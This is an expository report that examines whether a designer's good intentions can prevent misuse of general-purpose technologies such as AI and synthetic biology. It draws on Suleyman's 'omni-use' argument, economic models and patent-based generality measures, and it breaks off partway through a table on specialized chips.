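# General-Purpose Technology and Misuse: Why a Designer's Good Intentions Do Not Prevent Harmful Uses

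## The claim and the terms it uses

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across many sectors, that keeps improving, and that makes innovation in those sectors more productive. Electricity and computing are the usual examples, and economists often include artificial intelligence (AI). Technologies with so many uses are bound to have some harmful ones. Governments, courts and companies have often tried to deal with this by looking at intentions, either what the maker meant the technology for or what the buyer means to do with it. How far this approach can work is an old question in technology policy, and AI and synthetic biology (the design and engineering of organisms) have made it more pressing.

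*The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, is a prominent recent statement of doubt. Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI; Bhaskar is a writer and publisher. The wave is a cluster of technologies centred on AI and synthetic biology. The book's main concern is containment, Suleyman's term for the ability to monitor, curtail, control and if necessary close down a technology. Its seventh chapter names four features that make the wave hard to contain: omni-use (the technologies serve a great many purposes), asymmetry (a weak actor can badly hurt a strong one), hyper-evolution (very fast improvement and branching into new fields) and autonomy (systems that act with less and less human direction).

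In their discussion of omni-use, Suleyman and Bhaskar write, "Over time, technology tends toward generality." They conclude that harmful uses of the coming technologies, including weapons, will be possible whether or not anybody intended them. This conclusion leaves open how often people will actually put the technologies to those uses. The phrase "tends toward generality" is also a little ambiguous. It could mean that a single technology picks up new uses as it ages, as graphics chips did when they moved from computer games to AI, or that each generation of technologies is broader than the last.

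### Dual use, omni-use and misuse

"Dual use" has two meanings, and writers switch between them. In the older sense, a dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) uses this sense because it is about how one state can tell whether another's AI poses a military threat. In the broader sense, a dual-use technology can do both good and harm. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) applies this sense to simulations that run on language models (AI systems that produce text). A policymaker could use such a simulation to test a measure before enacting it, and someone else could use the same simulation to refine a scheme of mass manipulation.

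"Dual-use" can mean having both civilian and military uses, or having both beneficial and harmful ones. Software that helps an army hospital sort its wounded is military and, on most views, beneficial, while a fraudster who writes scam emails with a commercial chatbot does harm with a civilian product. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gives both meanings in one sentence, but isn't quite right to treat the second as a more general version of the first. Suleyman also gives both. The second meaning is the one that matters for misuse, except where a treaty or export rule applies specifically to military use.

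Both definitions also suggest that a technology has two distinct uses, which is often too simple. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), in its discussion of drone swarms and other emergency technologies, treats dual use more broadly, as the movement of capabilities from one domain to another. A system that finds vulnerable people could later be used to pick out "suspicious" behaviour, and maps that relief workers made after a disaster could become useful for national security. Neither example involves turning a tool into a weapon, and people will disagree about whether the new uses are harmful at all.

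Suleyman has a different objection to "dual use", which is that "dual" understates the number of uses. The book's examples are a knife, which can chop onions or kill people, and the microphone, which served both the Nuremberg rallies and the Beatles. Suleyman and Bhaskar grant that most technologies are dual-use in some way, so the label does little to distinguish one technology from another. They replace it with "omni-use", which emphasizes the number of uses. They don't present multiple use as new, but they think technologies now become embedded faster, spread more widely, are easier to break into swappable parts and, above all, have broader applications. These are matters of degree, and "omni-use" has no defined threshold. "Generality" is a plainer name for the same property, the breadth of different ends a technology can serve without anyone rebuilding it.

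Generality and dual use are different. A gas centrifuge is clearly dual-use, because it can enrich uranium to a low level for power station fuel or to a higher level for a bomb. But it is also narrow. It only separates heavier molecules from lighter ones, so inspectors can count the machines and measure how far the operators have enriched the uranium. No comparable inspection works for a computer, because it runs whatever program its owner loads.

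*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) contrasts general-purpose technology with a toaster, which cannot design a bioweapon but can do little except make toast. The paper borrows the computer scientist Ed Felten's phrase "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer" for the mistaken belief that an engineer could build a computer that does everything except a handful of forbidden things. According to the paper, there is no simple or reliable way to do this without giving up much of the flexibility that makes the machine useful. The paper accepts that people can partially restrict such systems in various ways, and denies only that one comprehensive method will work everywhere.

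A narrow technology may or may not be dual-use, but a general one almost always is, because a large enough set of possible uses will include some bad ones. Hickey, who wrote *The GPT Dilemma* at OpenAI, describes the difference in terms of the time, money and work it takes to convert a civilian capability into a military one. Converting a foundation model (a large AI model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks) takes less of these than converting a narrow system. A model that helps doctors with diagnosis could, with some adaptation, help medics with battlefield triage, and a customer-support model could be used for intelligence analysis.

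Hickey takes two further measures from the researchers Vaynman and Volpe. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell civilian use from military use, and integration is how deeply both sectors have adopted the technology. Technologies with low distinguishability and high integration are the hardest to monitor. Hickey thinks foundation models mostly fall into that group, though their distinguishability varies considerably between stages of development. The conversion examples are hypothetical, so they illustrate the idea more than they support it. The paper is about states monitoring other states, but a company monitoring its customers has much the same difficulty, and usually has less information than an intelligence service.

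Misuse, finally, is harm that a person causes on purpose with a technology. An accident is not misuse, and neither is harm from an AI system that acts against its instructions. In an earlier chapter of *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman and Bhaskar list inventions with effects their makers didn't plan, without separating misuse from other unplanned outcomes. Edison meant the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, and was horrified that most people wanted music. Refrigerator manufacturers did not intend to damage the ozone layer. Nobel intended his explosives only for mining and railway building. In all three cases, makers lost control of what became of their work. But playing music on the phonograph was harmless, and the ozone hole was a side effect of the ordinary use of refrigerators. Only Nobel's explosives, which other people used to kill, come close to misuse.

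### Two kinds of intent

The designer's intent is what the makers of a technology meant it for, and the user's intent is what a particular person means to do with it. Hagendorff (2019) makes this distinction in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, a paper on whether researchers should withhold some of their results, and describes the usual worry as a well-meaning scientist followed by a malevolent user. Hagendorff also warns against relying too heavily on "good" and "bad", because an intention is bad from the standpoint of some ethical theory, and bad intentions owe a lot to the situations people are in. In practice, anyone who sorts users by their purposes has to decide whose view of a bad purpose to apply, and a government and its dissidents will not agree on that.

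Controlling a technology by intent alone means relying on at least one of two hopes. The first is that if the people who build a tool are decent and clear about its purpose, the tool will be safe and mostly serve that purpose. The second is that someone can identify bad users before they do any damage. A company can hold either hope without the other. For example, it might admit that its product could do terrible things but still sell it on the grounds that it vets its customers carefully.

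*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of hazards for the writers of technical standards, includes an entry on misuse "beyond original purpose" and gives the example of a language model that helps someone write malware. The phrase fits a general tool poorly. Malware is code, and the developers trained the model to write code, so the malware author has used it for exactly the kind of task it was for. The use is wrong because of what the user intends, and we can't tell it apart from acceptable coding by looking at the designer's purpose.

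Suleyman's claim about generality challenges the hope that well-meaning makers produce safe tools, but it does not imply that design makes no difference. He dismisses the idea that technology is "value neutral" as close to meaningless. Soon after the examples of Edison and Nobel, he insists that technologists remain responsible because decisions at the source can still shape what happens later. A designer can leave a capability out or make it harder to reach, which takes more than good intentions.

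### The argument in four premises

Observing that a technology is general-purpose is not enough to reach a conclusion about controls. The full argument is as follows.

1. Important technologies are general, or become so.
2. A designer's purpose does not limit what a general tool can do.
3. A tool, or its supplier, cannot reliably read a user's purpose.
4. Among many users, some will want to do harm and will manage it.

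Therefore, controls that rest on intent alone will fail.

The premises about generality and about designers are roughly Suleyman's claim. The premise about reading a user's purpose is needed because a supplier who could tell what users intended could safely distribute even a very dangerous tool by giving it only to people who mean well. The premise about harmful users is needed because even a very general capability does no harm through misuse if nobody wants to abuse it or nobody can.

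Hagendorff starts from an assumption close to that last premise, that some people with clearly malign motives will always try to exploit whatever is technically possible. Hagendorff considers this assumption necessary and does not try to demonstrate it. It is hard to dispute, but it covers only motive, and the premise also includes the claim that some of these people will succeed. On that point, Hagendorff predicts that "deskilling" (ready-made software and how-to guides that reduce the expertise a task requires) will steadily increase the number of people able to do harm with machine learning. The chance of success is probably very different for writing a scam email than for making a pathogen, and this part of the argument most needs evidence.

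The words "fail" and "reliably" need some care in this argument. "Fail" has to mean that enough harm gets through to matter, and how much matters depends on the worst thing a single user can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has a million users, that one in ten thousand of them means harm, and that its screening catches 95 of those hundred people. If the remaining five can only send scam emails, most people would call the screening a success. If any of them could start an epidemic, it has failed. Whether screening works "reliably" also depends on how many honest users it wrongly turns away. If it rejects one in a hundred of them, it turns away about ten thousand people in order to stop ninety-five.

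The other word is "alone", which leaves open that attention to intent could do some good, as the screening in the example does. The conclusion also does not apply to controls that work without knowing anyone's intent, such as removing a capability from a product. Someone could accept every step of the argument and still think that containment is possible.

### What critics made of the history

Critics of *The Coming Wave* have mainly criticized its history and its remedies. In *AI's Wave*, a review for the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, Mitcham and Fuchs (2024) write that professional historians of technology would call the wave metaphor simplistic, but they don't name a historian or develop the point. They consider the book's core analytical contribution to be its picture of AI as an omni-use, fast-evolving technology. They are harsher about its policy proposals, many of which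 they find naive.

Fisher and Severini (2025) develop the complaint about history more fully in *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of the assumptions behind predictions about AI. They find it hard to tell why Suleyman thinks technology must advance as it does. He sometimes seems to treat exponential growth as a built-in property of technology, and sometimes as the result of outside causes such as demand, falling costs and the incentives of chief executives. This, they say, turns "technology" into a "Promethean monolith" living out its own fate.

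Parts of the text support this. The opening chapter describes a "seemingly immutable law" by which technologies get cheaper and spread, while a later chapter calls everything about a given technology contingent and path-dependent. But the book also disclaims technological determinism and names the human motives it has in mind, including great-power rivalry, profit and ego.

Reviewers in two military publications disagree about the danger. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), writing in *Joint Force Quarterly*, accept Suleyman's account of the containment problem but object to his reliance on the nation-state to solve it. Worley, in a review for Air University, thinks Suleyman's book overstates the threat and says too little about synthetic biology.

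If the historical complaint is right, it undermines only part of the first premise. The claim that technology has tended toward generality throughout its history would need a lot of evidence, and a metaphor about waves does not provide it. But the rest of the argument applies to any technology that is already general, however it became so, and none of these critics denies that AI is one. The historical tendency is needed only to extend the conclusion to technologies that are still narrow or not yet invented.

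## What makes a technology general-purpose

The argument about intent assumes that important technologies are general, or become so, and a test for which ones are would help. Economists have worked on such a test since the early 1990s to explain why long periods of growth seem to depend on a few technologies, such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) introduced the term "general purpose technologies" in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, and most later work starts from their definition.

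### The three criteria and the feedback loop

This report uses Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's three criteria for a general-purpose technology: pervasiveness (use across many sectors), scope for improvement, and innovational complementarities. Innovational complementarities mean that an advance in the core technology makes research and development more productive in the sectors that use it.

Semiconductors were the leading example of a general-purpose technology when Bresnahan and Trajtenberg wrote. Transistors went first into hearing aids and soon afterwards into radios, televisions and computers. The microprocessor then made new products possible, such as personal computers and CT scanners. The sectors that make these products all buy chips, but they need not have anything else in common.

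A general-purpose technology differs from a product that merely sells everywhere because it leads to complementary inventions. Baily, Byrne and colleagues compare the light bulb with the electric dynamo in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025). Good lighting made nearly every workplace more productive, but once everyone had it the gains mostly stopped. The dynamo, together with wiring and motors, let factory owners rearrange their buildings, because machines no longer had to connect by belts to a central engine. That led to further inventions, each with its own gains.

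In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, a firm makes the core technology and chooses its quality, z. Each sector that uses it chooses how far to develop its own technology, T. The sector's profit depends on z, T, the price of the core technology and the cost of the sector's own research. The key assumption is that an extra dollar of a sector's research is worth more when z is higher. A better core therefore leads each sector to invest more in applications. Better applications raise demand for the core, which gives its maker a reason to improve it again. A better or cheaper core also attracts sectors that previously had no profitable use for it.

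In the model, innovation is "too little, too late" compared with what would be best for everyone. In an invented example, a chip maker chooses its level of improvement, z, and an application firm chooses its own, T. Together they create value worth 3z + 3T + zT, where the last term is the complementarity. Their research costs are z² and T², and they split the value equally. Each firm does best by stopping at 1 if the other does too, and their combined net gain is 5. A single owner of both firms would raise both z and T to 3 and gain 9. The separate firms stop early because each pays the full cost of its own improvements but gets only half the benefit.

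In the model, the price of the core technology divides the gains between its maker and the sectors that use it. A price above production cost discourages those sectors, while a price equal to production cost leaves the maker nothing to spend on research, so no single price solves both problems. Each sector would also like the others to pay for improvements. If car makers pay for better chips, hearing-aid makers get better chips as well, but car makers have no reason to take that benefit into account.

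Innovation comes too late mostly because each side has trouble predicting what the other will do. A computer maker can start designing its next machine from what Intel announces about its next chip, but can't finish until it has the chip. In a version of the model where the two sides take turns innovating, there is less innovation at every step when each side finds it harder to predict the other.

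Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model leaves out harm because it makes the simplifying assumption that changes in a sector's gains are perfectly correlated with changes in social surplus, the total benefit to everyone. This was reasonable for their purpose, since it let them ignore the peculiarities of each market, but it means that no sector can profit by hurting other people. If a ring of fraudsters bought computers, its takings would count in the model as a benefit to society. One of the paper's examples of a helpful customer is the US Defense Department, whose purchases in the 1950s and 1960s advanced microelectronics for civilian buyers too, but the analysis leaves out what the department did with the electronics.

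### Measuring generality with patents

The criteria are qualitative, and economists have looked for numbers to go with them. The usual source is patents, because a patent lists earlier patents that it builds on. If later patents in many different fields cite an invention, it has presumably proved useful in many fields. Trajtenberg, Henderson and Jaffe (1997), in *University Versus Corporate Patents*, used an index of this kind to study how basic an invention is. The formula is

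G = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …),

where each s is the share of a patent's later citations that come from one technology class. Suppose that a patent has ten citations, nine from one class and one from another. The squared shares are 0.81 and 0.01, so G is 0.18. If the ten citations are instead spread evenly over five classes, each share is 0.2, the squares add up to 0.20, and G is 0.80. One can read G as the chance that two citations come from different classes, if someone picks them at random and may pick the same one twice.

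The index comes out too low for patents with few citations, since three citations can't span more than three classes. *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data* (Hall and Trajtenberg, 2004; GPTs are general-purpose technologies) corrects for this by multiplying G by N/(N − 1), where N is the number of citations. The correction raises the two scores above to 0.20 and 0.89.

Hall and Trajtenberg studied the 780 most-cited patents among about three million granted in the US between 1967 and 1999. They looked for patents in the top fifth of that group on generality, on the generality of the patents citing them, and on growth in their patent class. Twenty met all three criteria under at least one of five versions of the generality index. Eighteen were in information and communication technology, many of them in software and internet commerce. The other two were a process useful in papermaking and sewage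 treatment, and absorbable surgical stitches.

One of the twenty is the 1983 Freeny patent, which its owners later asserted successfully against Microsoft and Apple. Hall and Trajtenberg classify it with internet commerce, but they doubt that the inventor had that in mind. The index measures what other people later did with an invention, so the inventor's purpose does not affect the score.

The index is a rough measure even for its intended purpose. It treats all classes as equally far apart, but the US system divides one large area of chemistry into many classes, which makes chemical patents look more general than they are. Recent patents have had little time to collect citations. Some companies file patents mainly for leverage in lawsuits, and many inventors never file at all.

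A more basic gap for the study of misuse is that the formula doesn't distinguish good uses from bad ones. A later patent on a weapon component raises the score in the same way as a later patent on a hearing aid. Most criminals don't apply for patents, so the harmful uses that matter most will usually be missing from the data. A high score is decent evidence that people found many uses for something, but it doesn't measure how many of those uses were harmful.

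### Disputes over the category

Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, favour a wider definition. They list six characteristics, including having no close substitutes, starting out crude, and making possible technologies that change society and politics. They accept a technology that has one generic use rather than many different ones, if most of the economy depends on it. Their definition therefore includes the printing press, the railway and the three-masted sailing ship.

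This definition fits awkwardly with the idea that a general-purpose technology serves many different ends, because it includes the ship, which basically just carries things across water. But the ship suggests that this difference matters less for misuse than one might expect. In showing that the ship qualifies, Bekar and colleagues mention freight, passengers, messages and exploration, and also naval warfare, colonialism and the shipment of slaves from West Africa. This single function served some of the worst purposes in history because so many people had a reason to move things by sea.

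The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that the category is useful. In a 2011 discussion quoted by Bekar and colleagues, Field points out that a single-purpose invention such as the cotton gin can have enormous effects, while the felt-tipped pen is "general-purpose" and has hardly any. Field also questions whether steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to belong in one group. Bekar and colleagues reply that felt-tipped pens don't qualify because they have plenty of close substitutes. They also argue that all useful theory groups different things together, as when economists talk about monopolies and oligopolies.

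The boundary between general-purpose and other technologies is vague. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, observe that most technologies meet each of the three criteria to some degree, so general-purpose technologies differ from others only in how fully they meet them. One technology can also exceed another on one criterion and fall short of it on others. They find that electricity spread more widely through American industry than information technology did, while information technology improved faster and led to more new inventions.

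Moser and Nicholas raised another objection in 2004, when they used patent citations to test electricity, which is on almost every list of general-purpose technologies. Electricity patents had lower generality scores than patents in fields such as chemicals, and fewer citations each, so they concluded that electricity was not a general-purpose technology by the conventional definitions. Bekar and colleagues answer that patents for televisions and computers rarely cite electricity patents, even though these machines need electricity to work, because inventors stop mentioning a technology as it becomes universal.

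That reply seems right about the patents and gives another reason to distrust the index. But it also makes the category less informative, because Bekar and colleagues hold that a lack of evidence can make a technology's general-purpose status doubtful but can almost never disprove it. Productivity data don't provide an easy substitute test. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* compares the spread of electric power in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and finds no general productivity boost. Bekar and colleagues would not count this against electricity, because their definition does not require productivity effects.

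The argument about misuse depends on technologies having many uses and many users, so it doesn't require a sharp definition of "general-purpose." A technology just short of any proposed threshold would raise nearly the same difficulties as one just past it.

### Whether AI qualifies

For AI, improvement is the easiest criterion to establish. Baily and colleagues report that more efficient algorithms alone halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024. Cheaper hardware and richer data added to the improvement.

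Estimates of how pervasive AI is vary widely. In the surveys that Baily and colleagues compare, the US Census Bureau finds that about 9 percent of firms use AI, while the consultancy McKinsey finds 72 percent. Part of the gap arises because McKinsey's respondents come mainly from large corporations. But even among firms with at least 250 employees, the Census figure is only about 15 percent, so the wording of the questions probably matters more. The Census Bureau asks whether a firm used AI in the last two weeks to produce goods or services, while McKinsey asks about use in any business function, including marketing. A separate survey found that 40 percent of American workers aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code.

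The latest of these figures are from mid-2025, which is old for this field. Even so, low early figures would not rule AI out as a general-purpose technology. Jovanovic and Rousseau estimate that electricity supplied one percent of the power in the median manufacturing industry in 1894, and that its spread did not level off until about 1929.

Evidence for complementarities comes mostly from individual cases. In one experiment, programmers with an AI assistant finished tasks 56 percent faster. Radiology departments now use AI at every stage from scheduling to diagnosis. Baily and colleagues also argue that generative AI is an "invention of a method of invention", like the microscope, because it makes research more efficient. They conclude that it meets all three criteria for a general-purpose technology.

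Calvino, Haerle and Liu are slightly more cautious in *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, a 2025 OECD working paper, which says generative AI has "considerable potential to qualify" as one. PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology*, a trade-press report on the OECD analysis, gives its patent counts for 2000 to 2023. They cover more than twenty-one areas of application, with 32,780 patents in software, 5,994 in life and medical sciences and 1,420 in banking and finance. Software's large lead is hard to interpret because software is used in every sector.

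By 2026 some economists were treating it as settled that AI is a general-purpose technology. *AI and the Economy (2026)* says that AI satisfies all three conditions and spends only a few sentences on the point. The remaining doubts are mostly about profits and productivity. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry (2026)* accepts the broad case for calling AI general-purpose but describes the evidence on firms as mixed. In France, for example, firms that use AI are more productive largely because firms that were already productive adopted it, except among firms that develop their own AI. These doubts have little bearing on misuse, because a technology can be available for many purposes well before it raises anyone's profits.

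### Whether synthetic biology qualifies

The case for synthetic biology is weaker, and most of the evidence concerns biotechnology as a whole. Bekar and colleagues count biotechnology as an emerging general-purpose technology. In their account, understanding the genetic code was at first only a general principle. It became a technology once biologists had enzymes that cut DNA at a chosen sequence and ways to sort and join the fragments. The resulting process can make many products. They also cite Feldman and Yoon, who found in patent data that the joining technique, recombinant DNA, has some of the characteristics expected of a general-purpose technology.

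Hall and Trajtenberg found weaker evidence that genetic technologies are general-purpose. These technologies had more than their share of highly cited patents, and patents on genetically altered plants and animals grew quickly, but none of the twenty patents that passed the combined test was genetic. The data end in 1999, before much of what people now call synthetic biology existed, so they don't settle the question.

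Synthetic biology falls short mainly on pervasiveness. Medicine, farming and parts of the chemical industry use engineered organisms or their products, but banks and law firms, which need electricity and computers, have no obvious need for them. Synthetic biology does much better on improvement and on complementarities within the sectors it serves. It seems fair to call it a possible general-purpose technology that has not yet spread far enough.

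The number of sectors that use a technology matters less for misuse than for growth. Economists care about it because it determines the technology's effect on the whole economy. The danger from a technology depends much more on its worst uses, and one that only biologists use could still help somebody make a pathogen. Synthetic biology is general within biology, and that may be enough for the argument that a designer's good intentions do not prevent harmful uses.

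### Adding harmful applications to the model

Some economists have since added harm to such models. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a new technology that every sector can adopt but that may have many harmful uses. They assume that the damage grows in proportion to the technology's capabilities, and that some sectors will be unable to switch back to the old technology. Society learns about the danger over time, so the best policy is to adopt gradually. If the potential damage is large, adoption should generally be slower when the technology improves faster, because the possible harm also grows faster. Private firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

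In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) models two rival versions of a general-purpose technology, either of which may prove harmful, and notes that bad actors could increase the harm. In both models, however, the harm comes with adoption, and nobody decides to cause it or invests more in causing it when the tools improve.

A harmful application can be treated as one more sector in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's loop. A fraud ring has a payoff, a cost of developing its methods, and a use for the core technology. If better AI makes a software company's programmers more productive, it will probably do the same for people who write malware. As the core technology gets better and cheaper, some schemes that used to lose money will become profitable, just as new legitimate sectors start using chips when chips improve. The fraud ring's decision depends on the technology's quality and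 price, not on its maker's intentions.

Honest customers pay for nearly all the improvement, so the loop doesn't depend on demand from criminals. Harmful users still benefit, just as hearing-aid makers benefit from chips developed for cars. A supplier could lose every malicious customer with little change in revenue, so falling sales are unlikely to reveal the problem or correct it.

The prediction of too little innovation can also fail once harm is counted. In the invented example, suppose that misuse does 2zT of damage to outsiders, so the damage grows as the chip and the application improve. The best level for everyone together is then 1, which is the level the two firms already choose. If the damage is any greater, they innovate too much.

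The loop won't necessarily increase total harm, because defences are applications too. Spam filters and vaccines improve with the same core technologies as scams and pathogens, and which side gains more varies from case to case. Improvements in the core technology help a wrongdoer only with the parts of a scheme that depend on it. Better AI can write a more convincing scam email, but the scammer still has to find a way to collect the money.

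## Whether technologies tend toward generality

The economists' criteria can help identify a general-purpose technology once it exists, but they don't establish the first premise of the argument about intent, which is that technologies usually become general. Suleyman allows for exceptions. In a passage that the Issues in Science and Technology review quotes, he contrasts AI with a "constrained, single-task technology, stuck in a tiny niche with few dependencies", which he thinks would be much easier to contain. At least four mechanisms push technologies toward generality, but none of them affects every technology.

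### Larger markets for broader tools

A tool with more uses has more potential buyers, so its maker can spread the fixed cost of designing it over more units. This matters greatly for computer chips, which are expensive to design and cheap to copy. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) puts the cost of producing a specialized chip with the best technology of 2018 at about $80 million. That would be $1,000 per chip for 80,000 chips, but $1 per chip for 80 million. A chip for a small market therefore has to be far better at its job than a general processor to be worth buying. Sales of general processors also paid for their improvement, and by one estimate their performance has risen about 400,000-fold since 1971.

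This advantage largely disappears where most buyers want the same thing. Conti, Gambardella and Novelli (2019), in *Specializing in Generality*, distinguish "broad" demand, spread fairly evenly over many markets, from "deep" demand, where a few large markets contain most buyers. They predict that firms will invest in a general technology and sell it to other companies mainly when demand is broad or when the firms have no finished-product business of their own.

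One study tested this on American laser makers between 1993 and 2001, when some states adopted a regulation that made finished laser systems more expensive to produce. The regulation gave firms in those states a reason to sell plain lasers to other manufacturers instead, and the results matched the prediction. But industries often have room for both general and specialized products. Steel companies, for example, make both stainless steel, which is used in household hardware, surgical instruments and cars, and maraging steel, which is used mainly in aircraft and spacecraft.

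### Building new technologies from old ones

The economist W. Brian Arthur argues in *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, an excerpt from his book *The Nature of Technology*, that people build every new technology out of existing ones. A component can therefore acquire uses its inventor never considered. In the early 1900s Lee de Forest added a third electrode to a vacuum tube, hoping to detect radio signals better. By 1912 engineers, including de Forest, had combined this tube, the triode, with standard parts to make an amplifier. A slightly different circuit generated pure radio waves, which led to broadcasting. The triode could also act as a switch that a small voltage opened or closed. Switches wired together can perform logic, so the triode became a building block of early computers.

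Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, explains why a technology that ends up general may start with one narrow use. In Bresnahan's model, an inventor's expected profit from an invention A is

V(A) + k × s × V(A,B) − r,

where V(A) is what A earns in its own market and r is the cost of the research. V(A,B) is the extra value if someone combines A with another invention, B, and s is the share of it that goes to A's inventor. The last term, k, is the inventor's estimate of the chance that a useful B will turn up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that r is 10, s is one half and V(A,B) is 100. An inventor who is sure about B would go ahead even if A earned nothing by itself. If B belongs to an industry the inventor knows nothing about, k is zero, and A has to earn more than 10 in its original market.

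Several parts of modern computing were first built or funded for narrow purposes. Scientists and engineers built early electronic computers for calculations such as those for artillery tables and the design of the hydrogen bomb. IBM already sold office equipment, but in the 1930s it invested mostly in mechanical and electromechanical machines, and it took the computer seriously as a business machine only after about 1951. The World Wide Web's inventors intended it to be general, but its development was funded because physicists needed to share data.

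The web also gained uses because nobody had to ask permission to add one. In 1995 Microsoft was preparing its own closed online service. Bill Gates noticed that FedEx had put package tracking on the open internet, and he told colleagues how much work FedEx would have had to do to negotiate the same thing with Microsoft. Microsoft's service was the newer technology, but the internet quickly made it irrelevant. So how general a technology becomes depends partly on whether its owner lets others build on it.

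Recombination makes the whole stock of technologies more versatile, but many individual products stay narrow. Arthur (2009), in *Does Technology Evolve?*, accepts that most new technologies are useful only for their own purpose and that only a few become building blocks for others. One of Arthur's examples is the laser printer, which Gary Starkweather developed in the early 1970s from a computer, a laser and the copying process xerography. The printer only prints, although computers and lasers have many other uses.

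*Division of labour and the locus of inventive activity* (Arora, Gambardella and Rullani, 1997) describes a common arrangement in which some firms supply standard modules and others combine them into versions for particular users. The components then tend to be the general-purpose part. They may matter more for misuse than the products do, because someone who wants to do harm can often buy the same parts and put them together differently.

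### Programmable machines

A new use for the triode required a new circuit, whereas a computer needs only a new program. This possibility was not obvious in 1936, when engineers thought in terms of different machines for different purposes, according to the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*. That year the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols one at a time, following a fixed table of rules that determines what job it does.

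Turing then showed that a single machine of this kind, the universal machine, could do the work of all the others. Its input includes a description of another machine's table, written in symbols like any other data, and it carries out the steps that machine would have taken. The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *Computable Numbers and the Turing Machine, 1936* points out a surprising consequence: beyond a certain fixed level of complexity, harder tasks need only more storage, not more complicated machines.

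ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1946, was universal in theory, but its operators had to rewire it by hand for even a slightly different calculation. As Thompson and Spanuth explain, engineers solved this problem by designing computers that store their instructions in memory, and nearly all general-purpose processors still work this way.

In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk prompted by fights over copyright, the writer and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow (2011) argued that lawmakers treat computers like cars when they should treat them like wheels. Lawmakers can ban hands-free phones in cars because a car without one is still a car, but they can't do much about bank robbers by regulating wheels, because nobody knows how to make a wheel that works for everyone except robbers. Likewise, nobody knows how to build Felten's "almost-general-purpose" computer, one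 that won't run a certain kind of program, even though asking for it sounds like asking to remove a feature.

Some computers, such as games consoles and music streaming devices, appear to have only one function. Doctorow argues that these are complete computers with extra software that stops their owners from running anything else. A blender, by contrast, is limited by its hardware and could not run a dishwashing program.

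Turing's work supports Doctorow on this point. Unwanted programs use the same basic instructions as wanted ones, so an engineer can't remove the instructions they need without disabling wanted programs too. Inspecting programs before they run also has limits, because Turing proved that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will finish. A later theorem extends this to nearly every question about what a program will compute. A manufacturer can still block known programs or allow only approved ones, which may be good enough for a games console.

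Universality describes what a machine can compute given enough time and memory, so some calculations may still take too long to be useful. It also applies only to processing information. A program cannot turn a laptop into a centrifuge, although many machines that do physical work now contain computers.

### Models trained to predict

A conventional computer still needs somebody to write a program for each task. AI models trained to predict text or images remove much of that work. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* how these models differ from earlier AI built for a single task.

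A credit-scoring model is a typical single-task model. Developers collect records of past borrowers, including their income, their debts and whether they repaid. They adjust the model until its predictions match the known outcomes as closely as possible, and a lender then uses it to score new applicants. To screen tenants, developers would usually collect different records and build another model. People can do harm with a credit-scoring model, for example by refusing loans unfairly, but they can't use it to write a scam email.

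The developers of a language model start with a collection of text and no particular use in mind. They train the model to fill in hidden words or to predict the next word from the words before it. This is called self-supervised learning, because the right answers are already in the text. Nobody has to label the examples by hand, so the collection can be enormous and cover almost any subject.

A language model's predictions depend on many kinds of regularity. The missing word in a sentence about two medicines that people shouldn't take together depends on grammar and a little pharmacology, while the next line of a computer program depends on what the earlier lines do. During training, the model develops an internal representation in which numbers stand for words and the relations between them. Wang and colleagues leave open whether this amounts to representing meaning. The model is general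 because the same representation is useful for many tasks that nobody trained it to do.

People then adapt the model to their own purposes. The easiest way is prompting, which means describing the task in ordinary language. Another is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples of the task. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already works, so a company can do it without knowing how the original developers built the model. The developers need not know what the company is doing or why, though they may know more if they keep the model on their own servers than if they let people download it. People can end up using the same model to write children's stories, draft legal documents and help with programming.

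Developers do specify some of what these models can do. After the predictive stage, they train the models further, often to improve particular skills such as coding. Wang and colleagues argue that this extra training customizes a model that is already broad.

Self-supervised learning doesn't always produce a general model. Wang and colleagues note that some developers use it for specific tasks, and that BERT, an early language model trained to fill in missing words, can't produce fluent new text. A model trained only to predict the next move in chess games would presumably learn only about chess. Generality depends as much on the breadth of the training data as on the method, which is why biological foundation models, trained on DNA or protein sequences, are general only within biology.

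### Specialized chips and narrow technologies

Some evidence, including from computing, suggests that technologies can also become more specialized. Thompson and Spanuth argue that the economic cycle behind general processors had begun to reverse when they wrote. Graphics processors, for example, run at about a third of the speed of a typical general processor but do roughly 100 times as many calculations at once. This makes them much faster for work that splits into many similar pieces but slower for other work.

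Specialized chips were hard to sell while general ones improved quickly. At the peak, general processors got 48 percent better each year, and at that rate they would overtake a specialized chip with twice their speed in less than two years. Between 2008 and 2013 the rate was only 8 percent, and catching up would take about nine years. Thompson and Spanuth calculate how many specialized chips a buyer would need for the investment to pay off:

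| Advantage of the specialized chip | General chips improve 48% a year | General chips improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
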